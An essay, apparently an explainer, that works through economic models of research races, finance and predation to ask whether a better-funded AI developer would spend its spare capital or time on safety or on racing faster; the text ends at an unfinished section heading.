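# Unequal access to capital and the leader's safety margin in AI development races

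## What is a leader's safety margin, and why might capital change it?

In an AI development race, companies or countries compete to build the most capable AI systems first. This takes enormous sums, most of which go on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models). Competitors have unequal access to capital, which means they differ in how much money they can raise, at what cost and on what conditions. Economists have modelled research races since about 1980, and for roughly a decade writers on AI safety have worried that racing developers will take too few precautions. Existing arguments conflict on whether unequal funding makes that problem better or worse.

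Suppose two developers have equally good technology, but one can raise $100 billion a year and the other $20 billion. If the richer one can stay level with its rival for about $20 billion, it could use the other $80 billion to buy more chips and pull ahead, to hire safety researchers and give them the chips, or to cover its costs while it keeps a finished model off the market for half a year.

That $80 billion is slack, meaning money, compute or time beyond what a competitor needs to keep its position. The leader is the competitor with the most advanced technology, and a laggard is any competitor behind it. The lead is the distance between them, measured in capability or in the months the laggard would need to catch up. The prize is what a competitor gains by finishing first rather than later. "Finishing" is a loose word here. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of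 Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI may be a race with no end point, in which firms compete simply to stay ahead. They also concede that the advantage of being first may be weak, since latecomers can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes.

A safety margin is the precaution a developer takes beyond what racing allows. Even a developer that cares only about profit will take some precautions, because customers avoid dangerous products, victims sue and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than in older industries, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Only precaution beyond what these incentives produce counts as margin. A large safety budget may include no margin if the developer needs all of it to sell to banks and hospitals.

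Competition can lead AI companies to do less safety work. In the "race to the bottom" that Askell and colleagues describe, one company cuts its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. They end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems. That outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no company gains by changing only its own choice. A company that went back to being careful by itself would fall behind. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but Askell and colleagues say they don't race to the bottom in this way because regulation and liability have raised the minimum level of safety.

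### How a margin shows

A margin can take the form of safety spending, of delay, or of a stricter bar for release. They leave different traces.

Safety spending covers researchers, testing and the compute used for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their designers intend. Budgets and compute logs would show how much a developer spends, but outsiders mostly see promises. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on the alignment of very advanced AI, then disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI broke the promise. Even with accurate figures, developers can be compared by the dollars they spend on safety or by the share of their spending, and the two measures can disagree. A developer that spends $2 billion out of $40 billion on safety has a bigger safety budget but a smaller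 share than one that spends $500 million out of $5 billion. The dollar amount matters more if safety is a fixed set of problems, while the share is the better guide if the problems grow with the systems.

People can measure a delay only if they know the original date. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the public learned of the delay only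 because Amodei announced it. To address this problem, he had proposed two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether a company keeps such commitments.

How much a delay improves safety depends on the hazard, the rate per month at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a risk of about 11% over a year, and half that hazard over two years adds up to the same risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the hazard depend on how far the most advanced system exceeds a threshold of safety knowledge that rises at a steady rate. A system already above the threshold therefore continues to generate risk during a pause, until safety work catches up. Pacing, in this sense, means slowing capabilities so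 that safety work can keep up. Delaying the training of a model is safer than withholding a finished one, because a model that doesn't exist can't escape or be stolen.

The stricter bar is a standard that a model must meet before its developer trains it further or releases it. Askell and colleagues include the willingness to abandon a project. Outsiders can read the standard when a company publishes it, and they can sometimes see a model fail it. But the bar may depend on the competition. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing in a passage quoted by Futurism that if one developer paused while others went on, those "with the weakest protections would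 set the pace". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When a developer lowers its bar in this way, outsiders cannot immediately tell whether it has become less careful or its rivals have come closer.

### Rich is not the same as ahead

The richest AI lab is not always the most advanced, although people who talk about "the leading labs" tend to mean both. In 2017, Google was a rich leader. It had the revenue of a search monopoly, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Google published the design, and according to Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a small lab called OpenAI used it to overtake Google. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it was the poor leader (by Google's standards) and Google was the rich laggard.

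Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used Google as a warning against complacency in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series. He wrote that Google was behind before it had bet heavily on AI, but was putting up a serious fight within a year and a half of doing so. A rich laggard can, in effect, use its money to buy a lead later.

The nearest example of a poor laggard is the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, which had far less access to advanced chips than its American rivals. That September OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that much of the American lead until then had rested on chips, data and the capital to train at scale, and that o1 moved the contest to algorithms, where money matters less. So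 capital buys only some kinds of lead, and a rival can catch up even if the leader still has all its money.

The distinction between capital and lead matters for safety because safety spending comes out of capital, while the ability to delay a release depends mostly on the lead. Capital also helps with delay, since it covers wages while there is nothing new to sell. A poor leader has months to spare but may need the revenue from an early release. A rich laggard can fund as much alignment research as it likes, but every month it waits leaves it further behind. A poor laggard has neither resource. A rich leader has both, so if it turns out to be careful, nobody can tell whether its capital or its lead made the difference. The poor leader and the rich laggard are more informative cases because each has only one of the two.

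### Slack or acceleration

On one view, which I will not dress up as more than a hypothesis, capital makes the leader safer because it creates slack.

 

Safety precautions require money and time, so a developer with neither to spare cannot take them, even if it wants to. A richer developer can match its rival's pace and still have resources left for precautions. We can call this the slack hypothesis.

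This argument's best-known advocate is Aschenbrenner, although he writes about leads rather than money, and about countries rather than companies. He expects a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and he thinks developers may then need to stop for six months or move a large fraction of their compute from capabilities to alignment. He argues that the United States and its allies could "cash in" part of a two-year lead over China for such purposes, but that a two-month lead would leave them no margin and they would almost certainly race. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that the further ahead a company is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Amodei (2026), who is not a neutral source because he runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial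 lead" for the sake of its mission.

Aschenbrenner's argument supports a claim about capital only if money produces a lead and the leader chooses to use that lead for safety. The first condition is doubtful by his own account, since he credits algorithms with at least half of AI progress and thinks China could easily steal them. The lead may also be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Using the lead for safety could therefore help without reducing the risk enough.

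The opposing view, the acceleration hypothesis, is that the leader spends its extra capital on going faster. A developer that raises funds easily can buy chips its rival cannot afford. It also faces more pressure to win, because investors who have put in tens of billions expect the rewards of winning. In a January 2026 essay covered by Quartz, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more generally that competitors who place enormous value on being first will divert time and resources from safety, and that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

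Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the fullest case against racing. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is becoming too capable to handle safely, but these warnings help little if the developer cannot hold back. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models while it is at the frontier. Competition pulls people and AI labour out of safety and into capabilities. They also don't expect a big lead to be easy to get or keep, since rivals can steal a model's weights, train their own models on its outputs or sabotage the data centres. They argue against racing by nations, not against rich companies as such, so the acceleration hypothesis also needs the premise that capital makes a developer more inclined to race.

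Industry statements differ on whether a lab can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. If that holds even for the best-funded labs, a shortage of money is not what stops them. But Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as expecting voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety bars. Anthropic's six-week slowdown shows that a lab can slow down alone to a small extent.

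A condition from Askell and colleagues helps to locate the disagreement. Let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival being careful. Let *a* be its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. It does best to be careful when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Under the slack hypothesis, capital mainly raises *b*, because a rich developer can survive being the only careful one. Under the acceleration hypothesis, it mainly raises *c*, because the developer has the means to turn a rival's caution into a winning lead and has backers who want it to. Both effects could occur at once, and the net effect would then depend on which is larger.

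### Buying both at once

Both hypotheses treat safety and speed as competing uses of the same money. So does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes safety work as an "alignment tax", the computation and time that racing developers try to minimise. But the same spending may advance both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for this, without accepting its conclusion. On this argument, researchers need advanced systems to study because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and advanced systems can do some of the alignment research themselves. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it gave up its pause commitment, writing that responsible developers who stopped would "lose their ability to do safety research".

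History gives some support to the idea that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In the same essay, though, he argues that current models offer plenty to study and that developers should now slow down to study them. Safety research may therefore need frontier models even if not every further advance is worth its risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even very good models do little to speed up some precautions, such as legislation and treaties.

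If money does buy both, a rich leader could have the industry's largest safety budget and its fastest-growing capabilities. That would fit either hypothesis, so the budget alone would not show which is right. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the hazard depends on the distance between capabilities and safety, so a developer that doubles its spending on both becomes safer only if its safety work advances faster than its capabilities.

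## Does a richer competitor try harder or ease off in a research race?

The classic economic models of research races leave out safety. Competitors choose only how hard to work on an invention, and economists worry about wasted money or slow progress. The models are still useful here because they predict how much a competitor wants to spend on speed. Any money it can raise beyond that is slack. A richer competitor that eases off could put the spare money or time into a safety margin, but it could also pay the money to shareholders.

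"Effort" below means research work, such as experiments run on chips. It differs from spending because a developer with cheap capital gets more effort for the same money.

### A lottery for one prize

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single investment at the start of the race. That investment gives it a constant chance per month of making the discovery, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of being first is its discovery rate divided by the combined rate of all firms.

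If firms don't mind waiting for their money, and the discovery rate is proportional to investment, Loury's race becomes a lottery in which each unit of investment is a ticket. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* describes how economists use the same lottery to study lobbying, lawsuits and elections. Fan, Kuang and Lu's *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) still uses it for players with unequal costs.

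Let two players compete for a prize worth *V*. Player *i* buys effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and wins with probability *x*ᵢ / (*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ). It adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings, which happens when

*V* × *x*ⱼ / (*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)² = *c*ᵢ.

The same condition holds for player *j* with the letters swapped. Solving both conditions together gives player *i*'s effort in equilibrium:

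*x*ᵢ = *V* × *c*ⱼ / (*c*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ)².

If effort costs each player 1 per unit, each exerts 0.25*V*. One player gains a threefold cost advantage if either its rival's cost triples or its own falls to a third.

| | Richer player's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Spending by each | Richer player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs of 1 | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* | 0.25*V* | 50% |
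| Rival's cost rises to 3 | 0.1875*V* | 0.0625*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.1875*V* | 75% |
| Own cost falls to ⅓ | 0.5625*V* | 0.1875*V* | 0.75*V* | 0.1875*V* | 75% |

The richer player reduces its effort when its advantage comes from a poorer rival, but increases its effort while spending less when the advantage comes from cheaper capital. It spends 0.1875*V* and wins 75% of the time in both cases, so someone who saw only its accounts could not tell them apart. But total effort, which determines how soon somebody makes the discovery, is three times as high when the advantage comes from cheaper capital.

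Suppose the richer player spent everything it saved on safety research, at the same price per unit as its other research. It would do one unit of safety work for every three units of capability work, whether or not its capital was cheap. With cheap capital, however, the discovery would arrive on average in a third of the time, leaving less time for precautions that money can't speed up, such as legislation.

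The threefold gap also makes the easing off look more important than it usually would be. If the players start with equal costs and the rival's rise by 20%, the richer player's effort falls by less than 1%. The fall is small because the rival's slight retreat makes each unit of the richer player's effort count for more but leaves less of the prize to win from the rival, and these effects almost cancel. If the richer player's own cost falls by a sixth instead, it gains the same relative advantage, but its effort rises by 19%. So for modest differences in the cost of capital, this model predicts acceleration and hardly any easing off.

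How much the richer player eases off also depends on luck. Corchón covers contests in which the chance of winning depends on effort raised to some power. A power of one gives the lottery above, and lower powers leave more to chance. With a power of one half, tripling the rival's cost cuts the richer player's effort by 7%, compared with 25% in the lottery.

The model also treats capital as a price, but a developer may instead face a limit on how much it can raise. If both players again pay 1 per unit but the rival cannot raise more than 0.1*V*, the richer player reduces its effort from 0.25*V* to about 0.22*V*. Raising the richer player's own limit has no effect once it can afford the effort it wants, so any further capital is slack. The lottery therefore supports the acceleration hypothesis when wealth means cheaper effort, and is consistent with the slack hypothesis when wealth means a higher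 limit. Which of these better describes a developer depends on its investors and lenders.

Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model so that firms pay for research as the race runs instead of at the start, and stop paying when somebody wins. A firm that faces more rivalry invests less in Loury's model, because it is more likely to have paid for nothing, but invests more in Lee and Wilde's. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, explain that a firm compares winning now with carrying on in an unfinished race. A faster rival makes carrying on worth less, so the firm gains more from a breakthrough today. By the same logic, a rival that slows down for lack of money lets the firm slow down too, even if the two are nearly level. AI developers pay in both ways, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay wages and electricity bills monthly.

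### Competitors with something to lose

A rich competitor is often rich because it already sells something, and this changes how much it gains from inventing. Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year from an old technology, and a new one would earn 100 a year for a firm that controls it alone. The incumbent would gain 40 a year by inventing it, while a challenger with no sales would gain 100. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, traces this "replacement effect" to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

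The effect drives the result in Reinganum's *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1983). In the model, spending more raises the chance of discovery without guaranteeing it, and the new technology makes the old one worthless. The incumbent invests less than the challenger because it keeps collecting its 60 until someone succeeds. Reinganum later extended the model to a series of inventions with many challengers, in which each winner becomes the next incumbent and invests less than the firms trying to replace it.

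Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by treating the race as an auction, in which the firm that spends the most is certain to get the patent. They also considered inventions that leave the old technology with some value. If the challenger wins, the two firms compete, which lowers their combined profit. Suppose the incumbent would earn 100 if it kept the whole market, but only 20 if it had to compete with the challenger, which would earn 50. The challenger will bid up to 50 for the patent. The incumbent will bid up to 80, the profit it would otherwise lose, so it outspends the challenger to keep it out.

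According to Gilbert's survey, this result requires that the highest spender be nearly sure to win, that the patent block every other way into the market, and that the challenger be unable to sell the patent to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can trade patents afterwards, an entrant that is better at research than the incumbent always wins the race. By contrast, Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that the replacement effect disappears if anyone may enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its investment in advance. The incumbent then has more reason to invest than any outsider.

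AI development fits the auction model poorly, because no patent kept OpenAI from building on Google's transformer and a developer can spend the most and still lose. But these models do separate a rich company's ability to spend from its incentive to spend. Google's search profits could pay for AI research, but they were also a reason not to hurry while nobody threatened them. Once ChatGPT threatened them, the same profits became a reason to spend heavily. This would fit Google's slow start and later catch-up, but ordinary corporate slowness followed by alarm would fit too.

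### When the leader can coast

Nobody can be ahead in Loury's race, because past research doesn't improve a firm's chances today. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) study races in which research accumulates. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, so a late starter cannot catch up in experience unless the leader stops. If the prize is too small to support two firms for the whole race, the late starter gives up immediately, however short the leader's head start, even though it might have won by luck. Both firms can see that the leader will be first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever the other does, and that the late starter will then have to quit, so the late starter would only lose money by staying in until then.

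This is called pre-emption, and it fails if the laggard can jump ahead of the leader. In another of their models, a firm can take one step towards the invention per period, or two at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's latest move one period late, so a laggard has a chance to catch up unseen.

Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and a two-step sprint costs 3. If both firms are four steps from the end, both sprint, and each spends 6 over two periods for an even chance of the prize. If the leader is four steps away and the laggard six, the laggard quits. The leader then takes one step per period and spends 4 over four periods, so the invention takes twice as long and costs the leader a third less than when the firms were level.

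A leader that is only one step ahead has to be unpredictable. If it always walked, the laggard would sprint and draw level, so four steps from the end the leader walks with a probability of 75% and sprints otherwise. Doubling the prize to 40 lowers that probability to about 21%, but doesn't change the behavior of a leader that is two steps ahead. If people expect AI to bring an enormous prize, a leader has little room to slow down when its lead is narrow, though it might still have room when its lead is wide.

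Fudenberg and colleagues find that the shorter the leader's delay in observing its rival, the smaller the lead it needs to make the rival quit. Developers that keep their best models private lengthen that delay and give each other more reason to sprint.

These firms all have the same costs, but Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, allow for differences. They find that the winner depends partly on the players' discount rates (how heavily they mark down future money) and on how efficiently they make progress. Gilbert points out that a firm can then be the effective leader even if it has done less research. If cheap capital lowers a firm's discount rate or its costs, a rich laggard could drive a poor leader out of the race. Harris and Vickers also find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Such a winner could wait without losing the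 race, but it has no reason to in these models because racing carries no risk of disaster.

### Working harder than whom?

Real leaders usually cannot be certain of staying ahead, and *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress depends partly on luck. The leader makes more effort than the laggard, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. The laggard is discouraged because it must catch up before it can win, and the leader can ease off a little because the laggard has slowed down. A leader can therefore work harder than its rival but less hard than it would if the two were level.

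In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, each firm must complete a research stage and then a development stage, and it can see when its rival completes a stage. A firm that is alone in the development stage always works harder than its rival. If the rival catches up, both work harder than before, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former laggard has more to win.

It is less clear whether a firm speeds up when it first takes the lead. Its rival may slow down or quit, which reduces the pressure on the leader. But the leader is also closer to the prize, which makes each further success more valuable. Grossman and Shapiro built examples in which the new leader slows down and others in which it speeds up. In their simulations over a wide range of costs, prizes and interest rates, the new leader sped up more often than not, and the firm that fell behind never increased its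 effort, although they note that it could in principle.

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a leader whose rival quits is more likely to speed up if the interest rate is high, because an impatient firm cares more about being close to the prize. Both firms face the same interest rate, so the model doesn't show whether a leader would be more relaxed if it alone could raise money cheaply.

Other assumptions about how knowledge builds up can reverse the pattern. Gilbert describes simulations from 2003 by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski, in which a firm's chance of discovery depends on both its current spending and everything it has learned so far. If experience brings diminishing returns, the laggard always invests more than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows. If experience brings increasing returns, the leader has more reason to keep investing, although a laggard that has learned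 enough still tries to catch up. For AI, the outcome depends on which kind of returns a developer gets from its existing models and know-how. A developer whose models do a growing share of its research may get increasing returns, in which case it would lose more by easing off.

### Evidence from firms and laboratories

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines data on British industry with a model of rivals whose technology is equal or unequal. Firms with equal technology have the most to gain from escaping tough competition, since it reduces their current profits. A laggard already makes little profit, so tough competition mainly reduces what it would earn after catching up. More competition should therefore encourage innovation by equal firms and discourage it by laggards.

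Their data cover 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell. The curve was steeper in industries where firms had similar technology, as the model predicts. To check that innovation was not causing the change in competition, they looked at changes in competition caused by policy, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and found a similar curve.

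This is good evidence that the distance between rivals matters, but it is indirect evidence about effort, because patents measure what research produces. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant in the smaller sample. They also did not compare rich firms with poor ones. If their result carries over to AI, American developers that are only a few months apart should be among those that competition pushes hardest.

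Studies of individual firms fit the discouragement story less well. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies, published between 1995 and 2004, that found that firms behind in a race tried to catch up. Being a challenger raised a firm's incentive to innovate, and defending a position lowered it. These findings are closer to Reinganum and Doraszelski than to Harris and Vickers.

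An experiment also called *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's race on laboratory volunteers. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, as predicted. But leaders did not invest more than laggards unless the laggards were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Laboratory players risk small sums and have no investors to answer to, so they may keep investing where a company would close the project. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a laggard will quit just because a model predicts it.

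Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, tested lottery contests between two players with unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, because the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. Unequal resources, which are closer to a funding gap, did not produce the same reaction. The difference matters for the leader, since in the lottery the richer player eased off only because its rival retreated from 0.25*V* to 0.0625*V*. If the rival had stayed at 0.25*V*, the richer player's best choice would have been to stay at 0.25*V* too.

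## Does it matter where the money comes from?

Two developers with $10 billion each to spend can differ in how long they are able to wait, because one may own the money outright while the other raised most of it from investors who can refuse to fund a plan they dislike. Finance theory offers an explanation for why some firms can raise more than others, and why a firm's own money leaves it more room for precaution than the same amount from investors.

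### Why investors turn down good projects

Investors usually can't see how well managers use their money. Holmstrom and Tirole's *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (1997) models a firm with a worthwhile project but too little money to pay for it. Its managers can run the project diligently or slack off. Slacking lowers the chance of success but gives them a private benefit, such as an easier life. Investors learn only whether the project succeeded.

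Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its chance of success is 70% if the managers are diligent and 20% if they slack, and slacking is worth 50 to them. The project therefore pays 140 on average with diligent managers and 40 with slack ones. Even counting the managers' 50, the total value with slacking is only 90, which is less than the project costs, so nobody would knowingly fund a firm whose managers will slack.

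Treat the managers as the firm's owners, and let *s* be what they keep if the project succeeds. They will be diligent only if

0.7 × *s* ≥ 0.2 × *s* + 50,

which means that *s* must be at least 100. That leaves at most 100 for the investors, who receive it 70% of the time, so they can expect no more than 70. If they only want to break even, they will put up 70 and the firm must find the other 30. A firm with 20 gets nothing, although its project would make an average profit of 40. It can't solve this by offering investors a bigger share, because then its managers would slack.

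If a safety delay cuts the payoff to 180, perhaps because rivals win some customers in the meantime, the project is still worthwhile, since it earns 126 on average. But the managers still need 100 to stay diligent, so investors can get at most 80, which is worth 56 to them on average. The firm now needs to put in 44 of its own money.

A firm with 35 can therefore race but cannot delay. It has to raise 65, and its investors will want about 93 from a success to cover that. A success is worth 200 if the firm races, which leaves the managers 107, enough to keep them from slacking. It is worth 180 if the firm delays, which leaves them 87, and they would do better to slack. Investors can work this out in advance, so they fund the race but not the delay.

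The same firm could afford a shorter delay that reduced its payoff by up to about 7. It would face the same obstacle if it wanted to spend money on safety instead of delaying. Safety research that costs 14 at the start and leaves the payoff at 200 also raises the firm's own contribution to 44.

This simple case supports only part of the slack hypothesis. A firm with 50 can wait, but it has no financial reason to. Its investors break even whatever it does, so the owners bear the whole average cost of the delay, which is 14. They will wait only if safety is worth at least 14 to them.

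### Equal budgets, unequal slack

Two firms could each start this project with 100 in the bank, one having supplied 60 itself and the other 35. They could hire the same people and buy the same chips, but only the first could have raised funding for a delay.

Old debts have a similar effect. In *Corporate Finance*, a set of lecture notes on this kind of model, Spiegel shows that money owed to earlier lenders reduces what a firm can promise to new ones. A firm with assets of 50 and secured debts of 15 is in the same position as a firm with assets of 35 and no debts.

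A firm with several businesses can promise investors that the proceeds of one will cover losses on another, so it needs less of its own money for each, provided they don't all fail together. By Spiegel's formula, a firm with two independent projects like the one above would need about 28 per project to fund the delay, instead of 44. Two bets on the same technology would bring no such saving. This is one reason to expect a conglomerate to raise money more easily than a company that only does AI, even if they hold the same cash.

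Capital market conditions also matter. If investors want a 10% return instead of breaking even, the firm needs about 36 to race and 49 to wait, so a firm with 45 that could have waited before can now only race. Holmstrom and Tirole find more generally that a shortage of capital hurts poorly capitalised firms most. In a slump, some developers would therefore lose the ability to wait while they could still afford to race.

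A poor firm can regain some of this freedom by accepting closer supervision. In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, a bank or similar investor can pay to watch the managers, which limits how much they gain by slacking. If supervision costs 5 and cuts the value of slacking from 50 to 25, the firm needs only about 14 of its own capital to fund the delayed project. The model does not consider that a safety delay can look a lot like slacking. An investor who can't judge how dangerous a system is may find it hard to tell a careful manager from a slow one.

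### Does cash win research races?

Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, add unobserved effort to Reinganum's model of a research race. Each firm must pay a fixed cost to enter. If it has too little cash, investors supply the rest, but they cannot verify how hard it works. Under the best contract, investors take all the firm's profits before anyone makes the discovery, and all of them afterwards if a rival wins, but only a share if the firm wins. A firm that needs more outside money must give up a larger share of its winnings, so it gains less by working hard.

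A firm therefore works harder when it has more cash of its own. With two firms, the rival also works harder in response, but its effort rises by less, so the firm with the extra cash becomes more likely to win. A firm likewise becomes less likely to win when its rival gets richer. Once a firm can cover the entry cost from its cash and what it can promise from its existing profits, giving it more cash doesn't change either firm's effort.

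In this model, more capital first makes a firm faster. It becomes slack only when the firm no longer needs to give investors a stake that weakens its effort. Giving money to a cash-poor laggard would also make the leader go faster.

Schroth and Szalay used US pharmaceutical patents granted from 1975 to 1999 to test the prediction about winning. Drug companies rely on patents to keep imitators away while they run clinical trials, so a patent is a reasonable sign that a firm has won a race. Because companies often file related patents together, they counted patents as a single race if the same firm filed them in the same week and later received them in the same week. This reduced 77,704 corporate patents to 37,283 races. They could match the winners of 8,399 of these races to the accounts of listed firms.

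Patent records don't show who lost, so Schroth and Szalay assumed 14 competitors in each race. Four were the firms with the most valuable earlier patents cited by the new ones, and the other ten were the remaining firms most likely to win according to a statistical model. Schroth and Szalay then estimated how a firm's chance of winning depended on its cash, total assets and patenting record relative to its rivals'. Firms might hold more cash when they expect to do well, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of cash. To correct for this, Schroth and Szalay used older accounts and rivals' characteristics to isolate differences in cash unrelated to a firm's hidden strengths.

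Cash mattered most for valuable patents and in later years. For the most cited 25% of patents between 1995 and 1999, the average competitor had an 8.0% chance of winning. One standard deviation more cash raised that chance by 4.7 percentage points, and one standard deviation more in total assets raised it by 8.3. Between 1990 and 1994, the effect of cash for the most cited 25% was only 1.3 points. Research spending followed a similar pattern. For the most cited 25%, 1% more cash was associated with about 0.4% more research spending in the early 1990s and 1.3% more in the late 1990s.

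These effects are large, but they rest on an educated guess about which firms were racing. The sample also leaves out private companies, for which Schroth and Szalay suspect financing matters even more. I would trust the direction of the result for AI but not the size, because an AI developer rarely wins anything as exclusive as a drug patent. The study also can't show what richer firms do about safety, because a drug company's research budget covers both safety trials and discovery, and higher spending could mean more of either.

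### Using money against a rival

A rich firm can also spend money to make its rival fail. For example, it can cut its prices until both firms lose money. It can bear the losses for longer than its rival, and it can raise its prices again once the rival is gone.

The economist Lester Telser analysed this strategy in 1966. According to *Excess Liquidity against Predation* (Zusai, 2012), Telser concluded that a rational incumbent would try to buy the newcomer instead of fighting it, and would threaten a price war to lower the purchase price. A newcomer with ample reserves could hold out for a higher price. But Telser took those reserves as given and didn't ask how a newcomer would raise them.

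Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain how relying on investors can make a firm vulnerable to its rivals. Investors keep managers honest by threatening to stop funding a firm that performs poorly, but this threat gives rivals a reason to make the firm perform poorly.

For example, suppose a price war would cost the rich firm 10, and the poorer firm's exit would be worth 40 to it. If the war raises the chance that the poorer firm's investors pull out from 20% to 60%, the rich firm's expected gain before costs is 16, so it starts the war. If the investors have promised to tolerate one bad year, the chance rises only to 40% and the expected gain is 8, so the rich firm doesn't start the war. But the promise also shields the poorer firm's managers from the consequences of slacking, so Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract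 is a compromise between deterring attacks and disciplining managers.

*Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* describes a case from the early American telephone business. The Bell system had served Madison, Wisconsin, for 16 years when a local company entered the market at half Bell's price. Bell cut its own rates to a quarter of their original level. Ten years later the newcomer had 2,500 subscribers in the city to Bell's 900, but it couldn't raise the money to build the long-distance network on which its future depended. After 13 years, during which Bell's rates were almost certainly below cost, the newcomer sold out to Bell for less than its shareholders had invested. Bell was the laggard in customers, but it was richer than the leader and used its money to win. Besides cutting prices, it also refused to connect the newcomer's calls and pressured banks not to lend to independent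 companies.

Under the threat of such an attack, money a firm hasn't spent may not be spare. In Zusai's model, a newcomer borrows a reserve solely to show that it could survive a price war. If the reserve is big enough, the incumbent never attacks and the newcomer never spends it. A firm that spent this apparently idle money on safety would invite the attack. A newcomer with little capital can't borrow enough, because its lender can't tell a real loss from a faked one, so it stays small to give the incumbent less reason to attack. Zusai also cites a study of the disk drive industry in which the economist Josh Lerner found that a capital market slump in the 1980s set off price cuts against entrants with little money of their own.

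AI developers could use releases as well as prices to hurt a rival. If investors judge a developer by its standing when it next raises money, a richer rival has a reason to launch a better model just beforehand. The poorer developer then has a reason to launch before its tests are complete. This extends Bolton and Scharfstein's argument to AI, which they did not study, but it suggests that one developer's wealth could reduce another's safety margin even if neither cares less about safety.

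### Will managers waste the slack?

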